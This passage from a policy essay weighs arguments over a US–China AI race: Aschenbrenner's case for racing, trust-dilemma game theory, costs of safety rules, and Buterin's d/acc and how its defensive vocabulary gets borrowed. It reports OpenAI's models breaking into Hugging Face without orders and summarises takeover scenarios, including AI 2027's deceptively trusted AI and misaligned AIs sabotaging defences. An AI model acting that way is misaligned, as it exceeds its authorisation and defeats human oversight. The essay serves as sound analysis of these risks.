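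He also wants binding rules for his own industry. Under his June proposal, qualified outsiders would test every model above a threshold of computing power for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block the release of a model that failed, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft. A month later he signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". In January a slowdown had seemed impossible to him because there was no way to enforce it, and the tools requested in that statement might provide one.

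### Washington's version

The American government has the same goal but a very different view of rules. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), President Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The first of the plan's three pillars is faster innovation, beginning with removing "red tape and onerous regulation". Federal agencies were to find and repeal rules that could hinder the use of AI, including environmental laws, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan* (2025).

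The White House also planned for safety, with investment in biosecurity, research on how to interpret and control AI systems, and government evaluation of the national-security risks of frontier models. But it included these measures in a programme for winning the race, whereas Amodei sees winning partly as a way to make more safety work possible.

Some of the plan's measures would restrict rivals' access to American AI, while others could widen it. The plan calls for stricter enforcement of chip export controls and, as Defense One (2025) reported, for features in advanced chips that would let officials verify their location. Yet CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, saw a shift away from restriction, because the administration had rescinded President Biden's global rules on chip exports and was promoting American technology abroad. The plan also encourages open-weight models, which Chinese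 laboratories can download too. Aschenbrenner had already noted that one Chinese model, Yi-34B, used essentially the same architecture as Llama 2, an American open model.

The Pentagon went further in one of its three memoranda on AI dated 9 January 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, 2026). In it, the secretary, Pete Hegseth, told commanders that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Al Majalla, *From development to doctrine*). Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend.

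Hegseth was writing about how quickly the armed forces should adopt AI, much of it from commercial companies, so his statement is not a call to train larger models. But he accepts less safety in order to be ahead, whereas Amodei wants to be ahead so that developers have more time to work on safety. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticises Hegseth's approach for measuring success by the rate of adoption instead of by whether the systems are reliable. An unreliable weapon can endanger the soldiers who use it, so adopting one early may not improve defence.

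### Slowing rivals and speeding up

People who agree on the need for a lead thus disagree about how to get one, and about which rules its holder should accept.

| | Slowing rivals | Speeding up | Rules and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Stop theft from laboratories | Build computing clusters in the United States | Slow down at critical moments if the lead allows |
| White House, 2025 | Enforce chip controls | Build data centres, promote adoption | Fewer regulations, some evaluation of risks |
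| Hegseth, January 2026 | – | Adopt military AI quickly | Accept imperfect alignment |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Tighten chip controls, stop distillation | Promote adoption and exports | Supports responsible development in general terms |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Deny chips to adversaries | Produce defences within a coalition | Mandatory tests, power to block release |

A lead is the gap between the dates on which two sides reach the same capability, so a country can widen it by delaying the other side or by arriving earlier. Suppose American laboratories would reach a dangerous capability in 24 months and Chinese laboratories in 30, which gives the Americans a lead of 6 months. Controls that delayed the Chinese laboratories until month 42 would widen the lead to 18 months. The Americans could then spend 12 months on extra testing, finish in month 36, and still be 6 months ahead.

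They could also get a lead of 18 months by arriving in month 12. But the dangerous capability would exist a year earlier, and governments and defenders would have half as long to prepare for it. If the Americans then spent 12 months being careful, they would reach month 24, when they would have arrived anyway. They would at least have a finished model to study during that year, which is a real advantage as long as nobody steals it.

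Speeding up works even less well if the follower is copying the leader. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of copying by *distillation*, which here means using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect an American model's answers and training their own models on them. Chinese laboratories also get American chips. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the computer maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train models in data centres in Southeast Asia, which is possible because American export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. As long as copying keeps Chinese laboratories close, a faster American release mainly gives them a better model to copy sooner.

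Anthropic's requests fit this diagnosis. It wants governments to close loopholes in chip controls, deter distillation and promote American AI abroad. The third is about spreading existing technology, and none requires training models faster.

Aschenbrenner would instead slow China by protecting the secrets of American training methods. In 2024 he doubted that a shortage of chips would hold China back, because it could already make adequate ones and could build power stations much faster than the United States. He thought the secrets might soon be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, and that Chinese spies could easily steal them. He therefore considered it most urgent to "lock down the AI labs".

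Anthropic cites more recent figures on chips. In one analysis, the computing power of all the AI chips that Huawei makes in 2026 comes to 4 per cent of Nvidia's total, falling to 2 per cent in 2027. Another study estimated that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. If these estimates are right, chip controls can do more than Aschenbrenner expected. Chip controls and the strict security he wants both aim to hold rivals back, but the security would probably slow American laboratories a little as well.

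Anthropic and Aschenbrenner both have a financial interest in the outcome. Anthropic's business would benefit if Chinese competitors had fewer chips and no access to its models' answers. Aschenbrenner later founded an AI-focused investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion, according to a course page at Aalborg University. That doesn't make either of them wrong, and Amodei's proposed tests would also bind his own company.

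Some of the argument does support speed. Amodei expects each generation of AI to help build the next, so whoever reaches that stage first may gain a growing lead, and he doesn't want it to be an authoritarian country. Chip controls will also lose their force within a few years, so democracies can't take a decade over the work. They need to move at least fast enough to stay ahead while the controls last. But that doesn't mean developers should go as fast as they can, or that governments should remove a safety rule that delays developers by three months when the lead is twelve.

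Holding a rival back is also dangerous, because the rival may see it as preparation for an attack. Aschenbrenner himself expects that, at least at first, each side will have "tremendous" incentives to disable the other's computing clusters before one of them gains an irreversible lead.

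## The case that racing in the name of defence defeats itself

Aschenbrenner recommends racing despite the danger of sabotage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept most of what he says about superintelligence but conclude that the United States should not race to build it. The title refers to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In November 2024, a US congressional advisory commission had recommended a similar programme for AGI.

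They accept, for the sake of argument, the racers' assumptions that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Then they ask what a race would be like if both were true.

### What a decisive advantage implies

The advantage would have to arrive suddenly. If AI improved armies gradually, other states could build their own systems and keep pace, or see defeat coming and intervene. The advantage would also have to prevent a nuclear power from retaliating, because the United States could not impose its will on a country that could still destroy a few American cities.

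A Chinese government that believed all this would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence. It could use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories before the project finished. It would risk American retaliation, but it might prefer that risk to permanent defeat, betting that neither side wanted a full nuclear war.

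Katzke and Futerman consider three ways around this danger. China might not realise what superintelligence meant, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to hurry. The United States might hide the project, but it would need enormous data centres, and even the original Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union. Or China might refrain from attacking because it expected to win, but that would require a very close race, in which the United States had no lead to use for safety work.

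The evidence on whether states would attack is mixed. In one war game, the countries that had fallen behind regularly went to war. Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, but the United States did not attack the Soviet bomb programme in the 1940s, even while it was the only country with atomic weapons.

If the project survived, its owners would have to control what they had built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a superintelligence is to escape control, but they argue that the danger is greater if, as the racers assume, it could defeat any army. Such a system could also defeat its owner's army, and it could gain that lead only if its abilities grew extremely fast, perhaps because AI was doing the research. Methods that controlled one generation might then fail on the next, with almost no time to invent new ones.

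Even a perfectly controlled system would give a few people power over everyone else in their own country. A company, a project leader or a security agency that could overwhelm foreign armies could also carry out a coup. A project that worked fast and in secret would leave the public and its representatives little chance to prevent this, so the race would endanger the democracy it was supposed to protect.

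This is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner, who believes in a decisive advantage. It is weaker against people who want a general technological lead, such as Anthropic, which says in its *2028* paper that it expects no final winner. Katzke and Futerman think the United States can keep such a lead without a race to superintelligence.

### A trust dilemma

The racers' prisoner's dilemma depends on racing alone being each side's best outcome. If racing alone is likely to end in war, loss of control or a coup, the game becomes a trust dilemma. The table gives A's payoffs, and B's are the mirror image. The prisoner's dilemma uses the same payoffs as before, and the trust dilemma uses those from Katzke and Futerman.

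| What A and B do | A's payoff, prisoner's dilemma | A's payoff, trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| A races, B holds back | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| A holds back, B races | 0 | 0 |

If B holds back, A gains by racing in the prisoner's dilemma (4 instead of 3) but loses by racing in the trust dilemma (2 instead of 10). If B races, A does better by racing in both games. The trust dilemma therefore has two stable outcomes, one where both sides hold back and one where both race, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other.

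A does not need to be very confident that B will hold back. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back earns A 10*p* on average, while racing earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race. The threshold depends on the payoffs, however. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, A would have to think B more likely than not to hold back.

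One of their examples shows how much expectations matter. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build the system. By the same reasoning, it should stop if inspections cut the chance of China building one to 5 per cent.

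Inspections are difficult because they have to show that a country is keeping its word without revealing so much that they help an attacker. Research on arms control suggests that this is easiest when a military technology is easy to tell apart from civilian ones and the economy does not depend on it. Katzke and Futerman admit that AI in general meets neither condition, but think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it needs giant data centres that satellites can see and no economy relies on a system that does not exist yet.

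This is the weakest step in their argument. American companies train their frontier models in commercial data centres and sell them as ordinary products. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show which model is being trained inside, so inspectors would need either access to the site or chips that report their own use.

### What a race does to safety work

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum arrive at a trust dilemma too, by changing the racers' payoffs one at a time. These are again A's payoffs.

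| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | A races alone | Both race | A holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the third row, racing is still never worse for A than holding back, so the conclusion depends on the last change, to the value they put on cooperation. War and loss of control also threaten a country that races alone, so they could have reached the conclusion sooner by lowering that country's payoff, which the second row leaves at 4.

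They add to the account of the dangers in *The Manhattan Trap* by listing five possible catastrophes: a takeover by misaligned AI, misuse by whoever controls the AI, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that together cause a collapse, and a gradual, unintended transfer of power to AI systems. Alignment research can prevent only the first. Preventing the others requires laws, treaties and institutions, and faster AI progress does not make legislatures work faster.

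Supporters of racing often answer that safety researchers need frontier models to study, so slowing down would also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that much of this research measures whether a model is dangerous, which is of little use if the developer will not stop when the result is bad. Faster progress also leaves less time to study each model before a stronger one replaces it, half as long if new models appear every six months instead of every twelve. AI systems might speed up safety research too, but a company in a race would be tempted to use them for capabilities research instead.

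They also doubt that the winner would dominate. A country with very advanced AI might defeat one 15 levels behind, but not one a single level behind. To get 15 levels ahead, it would have to prevent theft and copying, and survive sabotage by its rivals.

### No finish line

The American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) go further and reject the idea of an AI race altogether. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, they observe that the space race ended when astronauts landed on the Moon, whereas competition in AI has no such endpoint. A country that wanted to win for good would have to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research, or frighten it into permanent submission. They think politicians who want such a victory should say so.

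They add that a leader that speeds up often speeds up its followers too, because knowledge in AI spreads quickly. They make a partial exception for AI that improves itself, which could compound a lead, but they doubt that the gains would grow exponentially or escape limits such as electricity supply.

Together, the two arguments imply that a race raises the risk of war if the advantage is decisive, and that the racers stand to gain much less than they believe if it isn't. But a lead can be temporary and still valuable, as in the months when Firefox's developers had Mythos Preview and attackers did not. Arbel and Tokson accept that American superiority can be worth protecting, but they object to treating it as a reason to skip the cost-benefit analysis that governments apply to drugs, cars and power stations.

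They also think talk of a race helps cause one by setting off a security dilemma, in which each new round of investment seems to prove that the danger was real. AI fits this pattern unusually well. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. When a new model can find software flaws, Chinese officials cannot easily know whether an American company will use it to repair systems or an American agency will use it to break into theirs, and phrases such as Amodei's "eternal 1991" do little to reassure them.

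There is some evidence that China was not in the AI race that Americans thought they were running. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found that neither public statements nor known investments showed China to be pursuing an AGI race. The blogger Scott Alexander gives a similar account in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025). In his view, China planned to stay one or two years behind in models, catch up in chips over about a decade, and meanwhile put AI into factories, robots and drones faster than America did.

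This evidence is from 2025, when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote that no race to AGI was under way. Hegseth has since told American commanders that speed wins, so that claim is harder to defend now, at least for the United States. No one has measured how much American talk of a race has changed Chinese policy.

### The missile gap

Governments have entered arms races before because they misjudged a rival. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, many Americans feared that Soviet long-range missiles would soon far outnumber their own and could destroy American bombers on the ground. US intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union could have hundreds of these missiles within a few years. The US Air Force, which stood to gain from a build-up, gave the highest estimates, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting about his rockets. John F.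 Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

At that time American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. Satellites soon covered much more of it, and in September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably four. The United States was well ahead but still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Many historians think Soviet weakness was one reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962.

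The missile gap was a false alarm, but estimates of a rival can also be too low. The CIA once thought mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The risk of error in either direction is a reason to find out more about a rival before spending heavily to outrun it. With AI, anyone can test a model that a Chinese company has released, but outsiders know much less about the models it hasn't released.

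### A rival that races anyway

The obvious objection to these arguments is that a rival may race regardless. The side that holds back would then get the worst result in both games, and its restraint would not bind the rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race if it is certain that its opponent will race whatever it does. They deny that anyone can be that certain, because a country that races gives its opponent a reason to race too.

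Aschenbrenner's objection that each side would gain by cheating on a treaty is harder to answer. Katzke and Futerman reply that a secret project would carry the same risks of a coup and of losing control of the AI as an open race, so a rational government would cheat only if it thought the other side was cheating.

The disagreement is ultimately about how dangerous governments believe superintelligence is. A government that is confident it can control the system and the people who run it will prefer racing alone to mutual restraint. It then faces the prisoner's dilemma again, even if its confidence is mistaken. Inspectors can show it that its rival is holding back, but they can't convince it that superintelligence is dangerous.

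Threats might restrain a government that will not sign an agreement. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", under which each power would be ready to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could allow time for safety work and treaties, but only temporarily, because better algorithms will reduce the need for large data centres. It could also become very dangerous. If developers learned to keep out hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only way left to stop a project, and a state might fire them at a data centre because of a false report.

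Even willing governments would struggle to write a fair treaty. Alexander points out that the United States is mainly building AI while China is mainly building up its chip industry. A ban on building more advanced AI would stop the American work but let China keep developing its chip industry, so China would be in a stronger position when the ban ended. He thinks a fair treaty would have to wait five to ten years, limit Chinese chip development too, or compensate the United States in some other way.

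### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

Trump and Xi's two meetings in the autumn of 2026 give some idea of how much restraint is possible in practice. After Xi's state visit to Washington in September, both governments published texts, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. Both describe a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI, with another meeting due in November. The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the president's preferred term, but the Chinese text calls it AI.

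Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Such a channel could still prevent an accidental conflict. If an American company's models broke into a Chinese power company without orders, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, officials could quickly explain that it was not an attack. But the channel does not limit what either country may build.

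The second meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Both governments had published the September agreement in writing, but Bessent described the November one in a television interview.

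The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should work together to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. Neither side has explained how the military understanding would work, according to the headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The understanding would also be hard to check, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a person approved a strike or a machine launched it.

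The two meetings show that the rivals can agree on small steps while they compete. But neither meeting produced a limit on development that each side could verify the other was keeping, which they would need to escape the trust dilemma. In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that competition would not affect the promise about military decisions.

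### What safety rules cost

Some kinds of restraint would reduce a country's lead so little that it could adopt them alone. Alexander estimated how much of its lead the United States would lose by adopting the rules that safety advocates wanted in 2025. The main bills would have required the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help with mass-casualty attacks, and report dangerous results to the government.

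He started from the annual budgets of two non-profit organisations that already run such tests, METR and Apollo Research, which he put at about $5 million and $15 million. Allowing for higher salaries, he assumed that a large company would spend $25 million. He estimated that training OpenAI's next major model would cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add about a thousandth to that. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay were greater burdens, and suggested 1 per cent overall. He added another 1 per cent for the requirements he expected next, outside audits and chips that report their location.

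He put America's advantage in computing power at about tenfold, which he considered equivalent to one or two years. If training costs 2 per cent more, the advantage falls from 10 to about 9.8. The results below convert the loss into time, assuming that every tenfold increase in computing power takes one to two years and that smaller increases take proportionate shares of that time on a logarithmic scale.

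| Change | America's advantage in computing power | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules that add 2 per cent to training costs | 10 to 9.8 | 3 to 6 days |
| Rules ten times as expensive | 10 to 8.3 | 1 to 2 months |
| Large sales of advanced chips to China | 10 to 2 | 8 to 17 months |

The last row uses an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that such sales could reduce the American advantage to about twofold. Alexander finds it odd that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser in 2025, also wanted looser chip controls. By November 2026 China could buy Nvidia's H200 with a licence, although Bessent said it had ordered few.

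Alexander advocates AI safety and is defending his own side, and his 1 per cent figure comes from informal conversations. He also assumes that a model's quality depends mainly on computing power, because new methods soon spread from one country to the other. But he would have to be wrong by a very large factor before rules of this kind ended America's lead.

The estimate doesn't cover rules that can stop a release. If the tests Amodei has proposed held back a model for three months, rivals could gain up to three months on it, whatever the tests cost. A general pause would reduce the advantage more, though most of its supporters want one only if China joins. The advantage won't last either, since Alexander expects Chinese chips to compete seriously by about 2035.

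If he is right about the lighter rules, fear of China is no reason to oppose them, even if China races at full speed and signs no agreement. Some of these rules might help America stay ahead. Rules on data centre security would make it harder for Chinese spies to steal models. Chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle, and governments could also use them to check that everyone was keeping to a pause.

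## How d/acc's vocabulary can be borrowed, and what in d/acc resists it

Both sides of the dispute over racing can find support in Buterin's programme. He rejects a contest for a decisive lead, but he also thinks that holding technology back cannot work for long. A developer who wants to move faster could quote him on the limits of restraint and leave out his objection to that contest.

### Who uses the name

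The companies that build frontier models do not seem to borrow d/acc's vocabulary. In an essay that mostly urges caution, Pachocki gives defence as the best reason for training smarter models quickly, but he does not mention d/acc. OpenAI's nearest phrase, "controlled acceleration", means getting models to vetted defenders. The companies and Buterin both talk about defence, but that language is not specific to d/acc.

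The clearest direct use of the label comes from an investor, Matt Clifford of Entrepreneurs First, a firm that pays people a stipend while they look for co-founders and start companies. In 2023 he helped the British government negotiate its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. A few months later, his *Introducing def/acc at EF* (Clifford, 2024) announced a London programme for founders of defensive technology companies. In his view, a society facing a dangerous technology can "blunt the spear", by banning or regulating it, or "strengthen the shield". The firm offered $125,000 for 8 per cent of each company it chose, and another $125,000 that would turn into shares later. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed to take part.

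Clark's involvement links the label to a frontier developer, but the programme is a poor example of *relabelled acceleration*, which means faster general development described as defence although the defensive purpose barely changes what anyone builds. Clifford wanted to fund pandemic detection, cyberdefence and tools for telling true information from false, among other things, and a founder can build all of these without training a larger general model.

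Clifford quotes Buterin and keeps the idea of choosing which technologies to speed up, but def/acc drops "decentralised" and "democratic". One of his questions is what tools governments will need against terrorists with powerful cyber weapons. That is a reasonable question, but nothing in def/acc would lead a founder to turn down a product because it gave a government too much power over its citizens. Clifford also calls better defensive technology "close to a free lunch", which is too optimistic about dual-use technology.

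People closer to Buterin use the original name more strictly, at least sometimes. Owocki (2026) of Gitcoin, which funds open-source projects, argues in *The d/acc Ecosystem* that the movement must work out which projects actually reduce harm before funding them. Yet the plainest misuse Buterin reports comes from decentralisation enthusiasts he has come across who call themselves d/acc and describe their focus as "OFFENSE".

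### What a racer could quote

The sentence in *d/acc* most useful to someone arguing for racing is Buterin's claim that, unless the world is totalitarian, "not advancing is unstable". He argues that if most people hold back, those who carry on in secret will get ahead. He grants that restraint has worked in some cases, such as European food standards and, so far, nuclear non-proliferation, but he does not expect it to work forever. Amodei gives much the same reason for thinking that a general halt to AI would fail.

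Buterin is also hopeful about AI as a tool, partly because AI systems help people build other technologies and software has become much easier to write. According to Bankless' *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer*, he argued in May 2026 that AI could help prove mathematically that programs behave as intended, and that this would strengthen security even though models such as Claude Mythos make flaws easier to exploit. He also wants defensive technologies to arrive soon enough to protect people once superintelligent AI exists.

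A developer could use these remarks to argue that, because restraint fails and AI can build urgently needed defences, the world needs better AI quickly. Buterin would accept something like each of the premises, but the conclusion does not follow, because they make defences urgent, not better AI. He wants to use the AI of today and the near future, and he prefers tools that a person directs over highly autonomous agents. His hardware pause is meant for when a nearly superintelligent system starts to look dangerous.

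### What remains when a word goes missing

Buterin's best protection against selective quotation is his account of what goes wrong when one part of d/acc is missing.

A developer's case for speed is most likely to leave out "decentralised and democratic", which leaves defence under central control. Buterin's extreme example is a hypothetical world in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and sound for machines to interpret. He finds milder versions in food and vaccine companies that resist public scrutiny and keep their methods secret. He objects that the centre may itself be the source of the danger. Besides the possible origin of Covid, he cites the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air, and coercive vaccine mandates, which led to a political backlash that he thinks may last for decades.

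The objection applies almost unchanged to AI companies. OpenAI, whose models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, is one of the companies that offer to protect everyone else. A programme such as Daybreak still has a good reason to be centralised, since somebody has to check applicants and cut off those who abuse the model. But outsiders then need some way to check whoever does this.

Dropping "differential defensive" from d/acc leaves decentralised acceleration, which means spreading powerful technology widely in the belief that no single group can then dominate. Buterin thinks this might prevent a dictatorship by the particular group one fears. But it leaves attacks easy and has no good way to stop AI systems from disempowering humans in general. Publishing a model's weights is therefore not enough to make it d/acc, although Buterin strongly supports open source.

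Buterin argues that without "acceleration", d/acc becomes a programme for slowing down technology or the economy. He objects to the harm done by delay and the advantage that slowing down gives to cheats, and advocates of racing can use this contrast between accelerating and slowing down. His objection is slightly at odds with his own proposal for a pause of one or two years, but he can reconcile the two because he sees the pause as a stopgap and because a limit built into every industrial AI chip would be harder to cheat on than a promise.

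A new frontier model that one company controls offers acceleration but lacks the other two parts of d/acc, defence and decentralisation. It raises attackers' skills along with defenders', and the company decides who may use it.

### Two objections to the race

Buterin said something similar about AGI in February 2026. According to *Buterin Warns Against AGI Race, Pushes Decentralized AI Vision*, he wrote that the idea of "working on AGI" contains an error because it is "fundamentally undifferentiated" and suggests work that "someone else will do anyway two months later" if you stay out of it.

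The last remark is awkward for developers who say that others will build the models regardless. If they are right, a developer's own effort brings the technology forward by perhaps two months and mainly affects who has it first. A racer will reply that who has it first is what matters. Buterin would rather spend the effort on work that others might not do. His examples are AI models that run on a person's own machine, payments for online AI services that don't reveal who is paying, and cryptographic checks that a distant computer has done the requested computation. A company does not need the world's most capable model to develop any of them.

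He objects that Aschenbrenner's plan extends to superintelligence an attitude already present in export controls, that "we trust our side, but not the other side". He argues that this would bring the risks of a race, followed by a single centre of power. He would rather do the hard work of getting everybody to accept equal limits.

Buterin also distrusts the governments that Aschenbrenner wants to win. He thinks that if a superintelligence causes a catastrophe, a military will most likely be responsible, because armed forces take frightening risks and governments usually exempt them from safety rules. He applied the same standard to the United States during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, in which the company refused to allow its models to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Buterin called this position "very conservative and limited" and said he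 would think considerably better of Anthropic if it held firm and accepted the consequences. He added that in an ideal world, anyone building such weapons or surveillance systems would have only the open-weight models that everyone else has, according to an article on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC.

Buterin is just as wary of concentrated power when safety campaigners propose it. In 2021 he gave the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI and other technologies, a large amount of a joke cryptocurrency that he expected to collapse. The institute sold it for around $500 million and later turned to political campaigning for AI rules. He distanced himself from the campaign in March 2026, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety*. He feared that governments would ban open-source AI or back one "approved" company,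 and said that such approaches "make the rest of the world your enemy". He was putting about $40 million into secure hardware and software instead.

Some of this fear may be misplaced. In July 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that he did not think such bans useful, though he praised only models without dangerous capabilities. Buterin's own hardware pause would also need a large political campaign to persuade governments to require a trusted chip in every industrial AI machine. And he has less to offer than Aschenbrenner if a major power refuses to cooperate.

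### From the technology to its owner

Buterin's rule is to build technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". The technology itself should be more useful for building and protecting than for destroying. An air filter easily meets this standard because it removes viruses from a room whoever owns it and gives a terrorist no new way to hurt anybody. A proof that a program has no flaws of a certain kind also meets it, since the proof holds however clever the attacker's AI is, though it covers only the properties that somebody thought to prove.

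The owner of a general model that finds software flaws can truthfully say that people can use it for defence. If defenders receive it some months before attackers do, the owner can also say that it will help defence first. It is then easy to slip into claiming that "we are the defenders, so our technology is defensive." But "defensive" now describes the owner's intentions rather than the technology, since a thief could use the same model as a weapon.

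One way to notice the change is to ask what would happen if everybody got the technology tomorrow. Air filters would make the world safer. But in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, the blogger Zvi expects trouble if everybody gets the flaw-finding model, because attackers could do a lot of damage before defenders finished patching. He adds that attackers used to be short of talent, since most skilled people don't want to be criminals, and that AI removes the shortage. He concludes that "the good guy needs access to an actively superior model, first".

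Zvi is open about his assumptions, and his argument may be right about software in its present state, but it differs from Buterin's and needs different evidence. Someone who says that a technology favours defence has to show how attackers and defenders would use it, while someone who says that the right people have it has to show that they are careful, can keep it from being stolen, and will stay in charge of it.

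### How "safety" changed its meaning

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the language of safety changed in a similar way when AI companies began to work for armies. They call this change "safety revisionism". Both work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI.

They begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped invent the analysis of technological risk. Starr thought engineers should estimate how dangerous a machine was, and society should decide how much danger to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of everyday life. He proposed this during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so they think competition with China is no reason to give up such limits.

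Safety engineers then have to make a *safety case* to show that a system stays within its limit. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The strictest of the usual reliability levels allows a protective device to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI developers have kept the term "safety case" but dropped much of this practice. Google DeepMind's framework, for instance, uses a safety case to set a target, when the case is supposed to prove that the system meets a target set by somebody else. Other developers promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" but neither define the phrase nor give a number.

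The term "red-teaming" is also used more loosely now. In computer security it means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds. With AI models it often means trying to provoke harmful answers, from which an army can learn little about whether a model can reliably pick out a target on a battlefield. Regulators certify an aircraft for particular conditions rather than certifying vehicles in general. The Pentagon took a different course with generative AI. The work of its Task Force Lima ended in a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

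D/acc's vocabulary can be borrowed in the same way as the word "safety". A word keeps the respect it earned in a demanding field even after the people using it stop meeting that field's requirements, and they use the arms race as an excuse. "Defensive" is easier to stretch than "safety" because it has no comparable written standards, and no engineers or regulators who can object when it is misused.

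The paper overstates its case. It says worries about AI systems acting on their own are speculative, which is hard to maintain because OpenAI's models broke into another company without being told to. It also portrays AI safety advocates as supporting faster military adoption, although some of them want to stop frontier development.

### If the strongest AI is not aligned

The hardest challenge to d/acc comes from people who share Buterin's fear of superintelligence. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the next few years. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, wrongly believes it has aligned its AI. In the version where OpenBrain keeps racing, the AI wins the trust of the company and the government, and later wipes out humanity with a biological weapon.

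Buterin replied that July that the ending was far from certain even if the rest came true. His best argument uses the story's own assumptions. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can surely fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then. People would need only enough protection to survive the disease, not to defeat it completely.

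In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed with Buterin that a real attack would probably be messier than the one in the AI 2027 story, but thought the company with the strongest AI would by then have bought up or outcompeted its rivals. Buterin also wants everyone to have a loyal AI that runs on their own machine. Kokotajlo pointed out that in the story, nobody learns to make any AI loyal until it is too late.

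In the discussion that followed, the researcher Abram Demski objected that AI systems would be designing the defences, and misaligned ones could fail to produce the defence that would stop them, or produce a bad version. Having many AI companies might not help, because they train on similar data with similar methods. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, doubted that people build defences in time even without sabotage. He asked why, if defensive AI naturally stays ahead, there is no AI that talks people out of the delusions that chatbots have encouraged.

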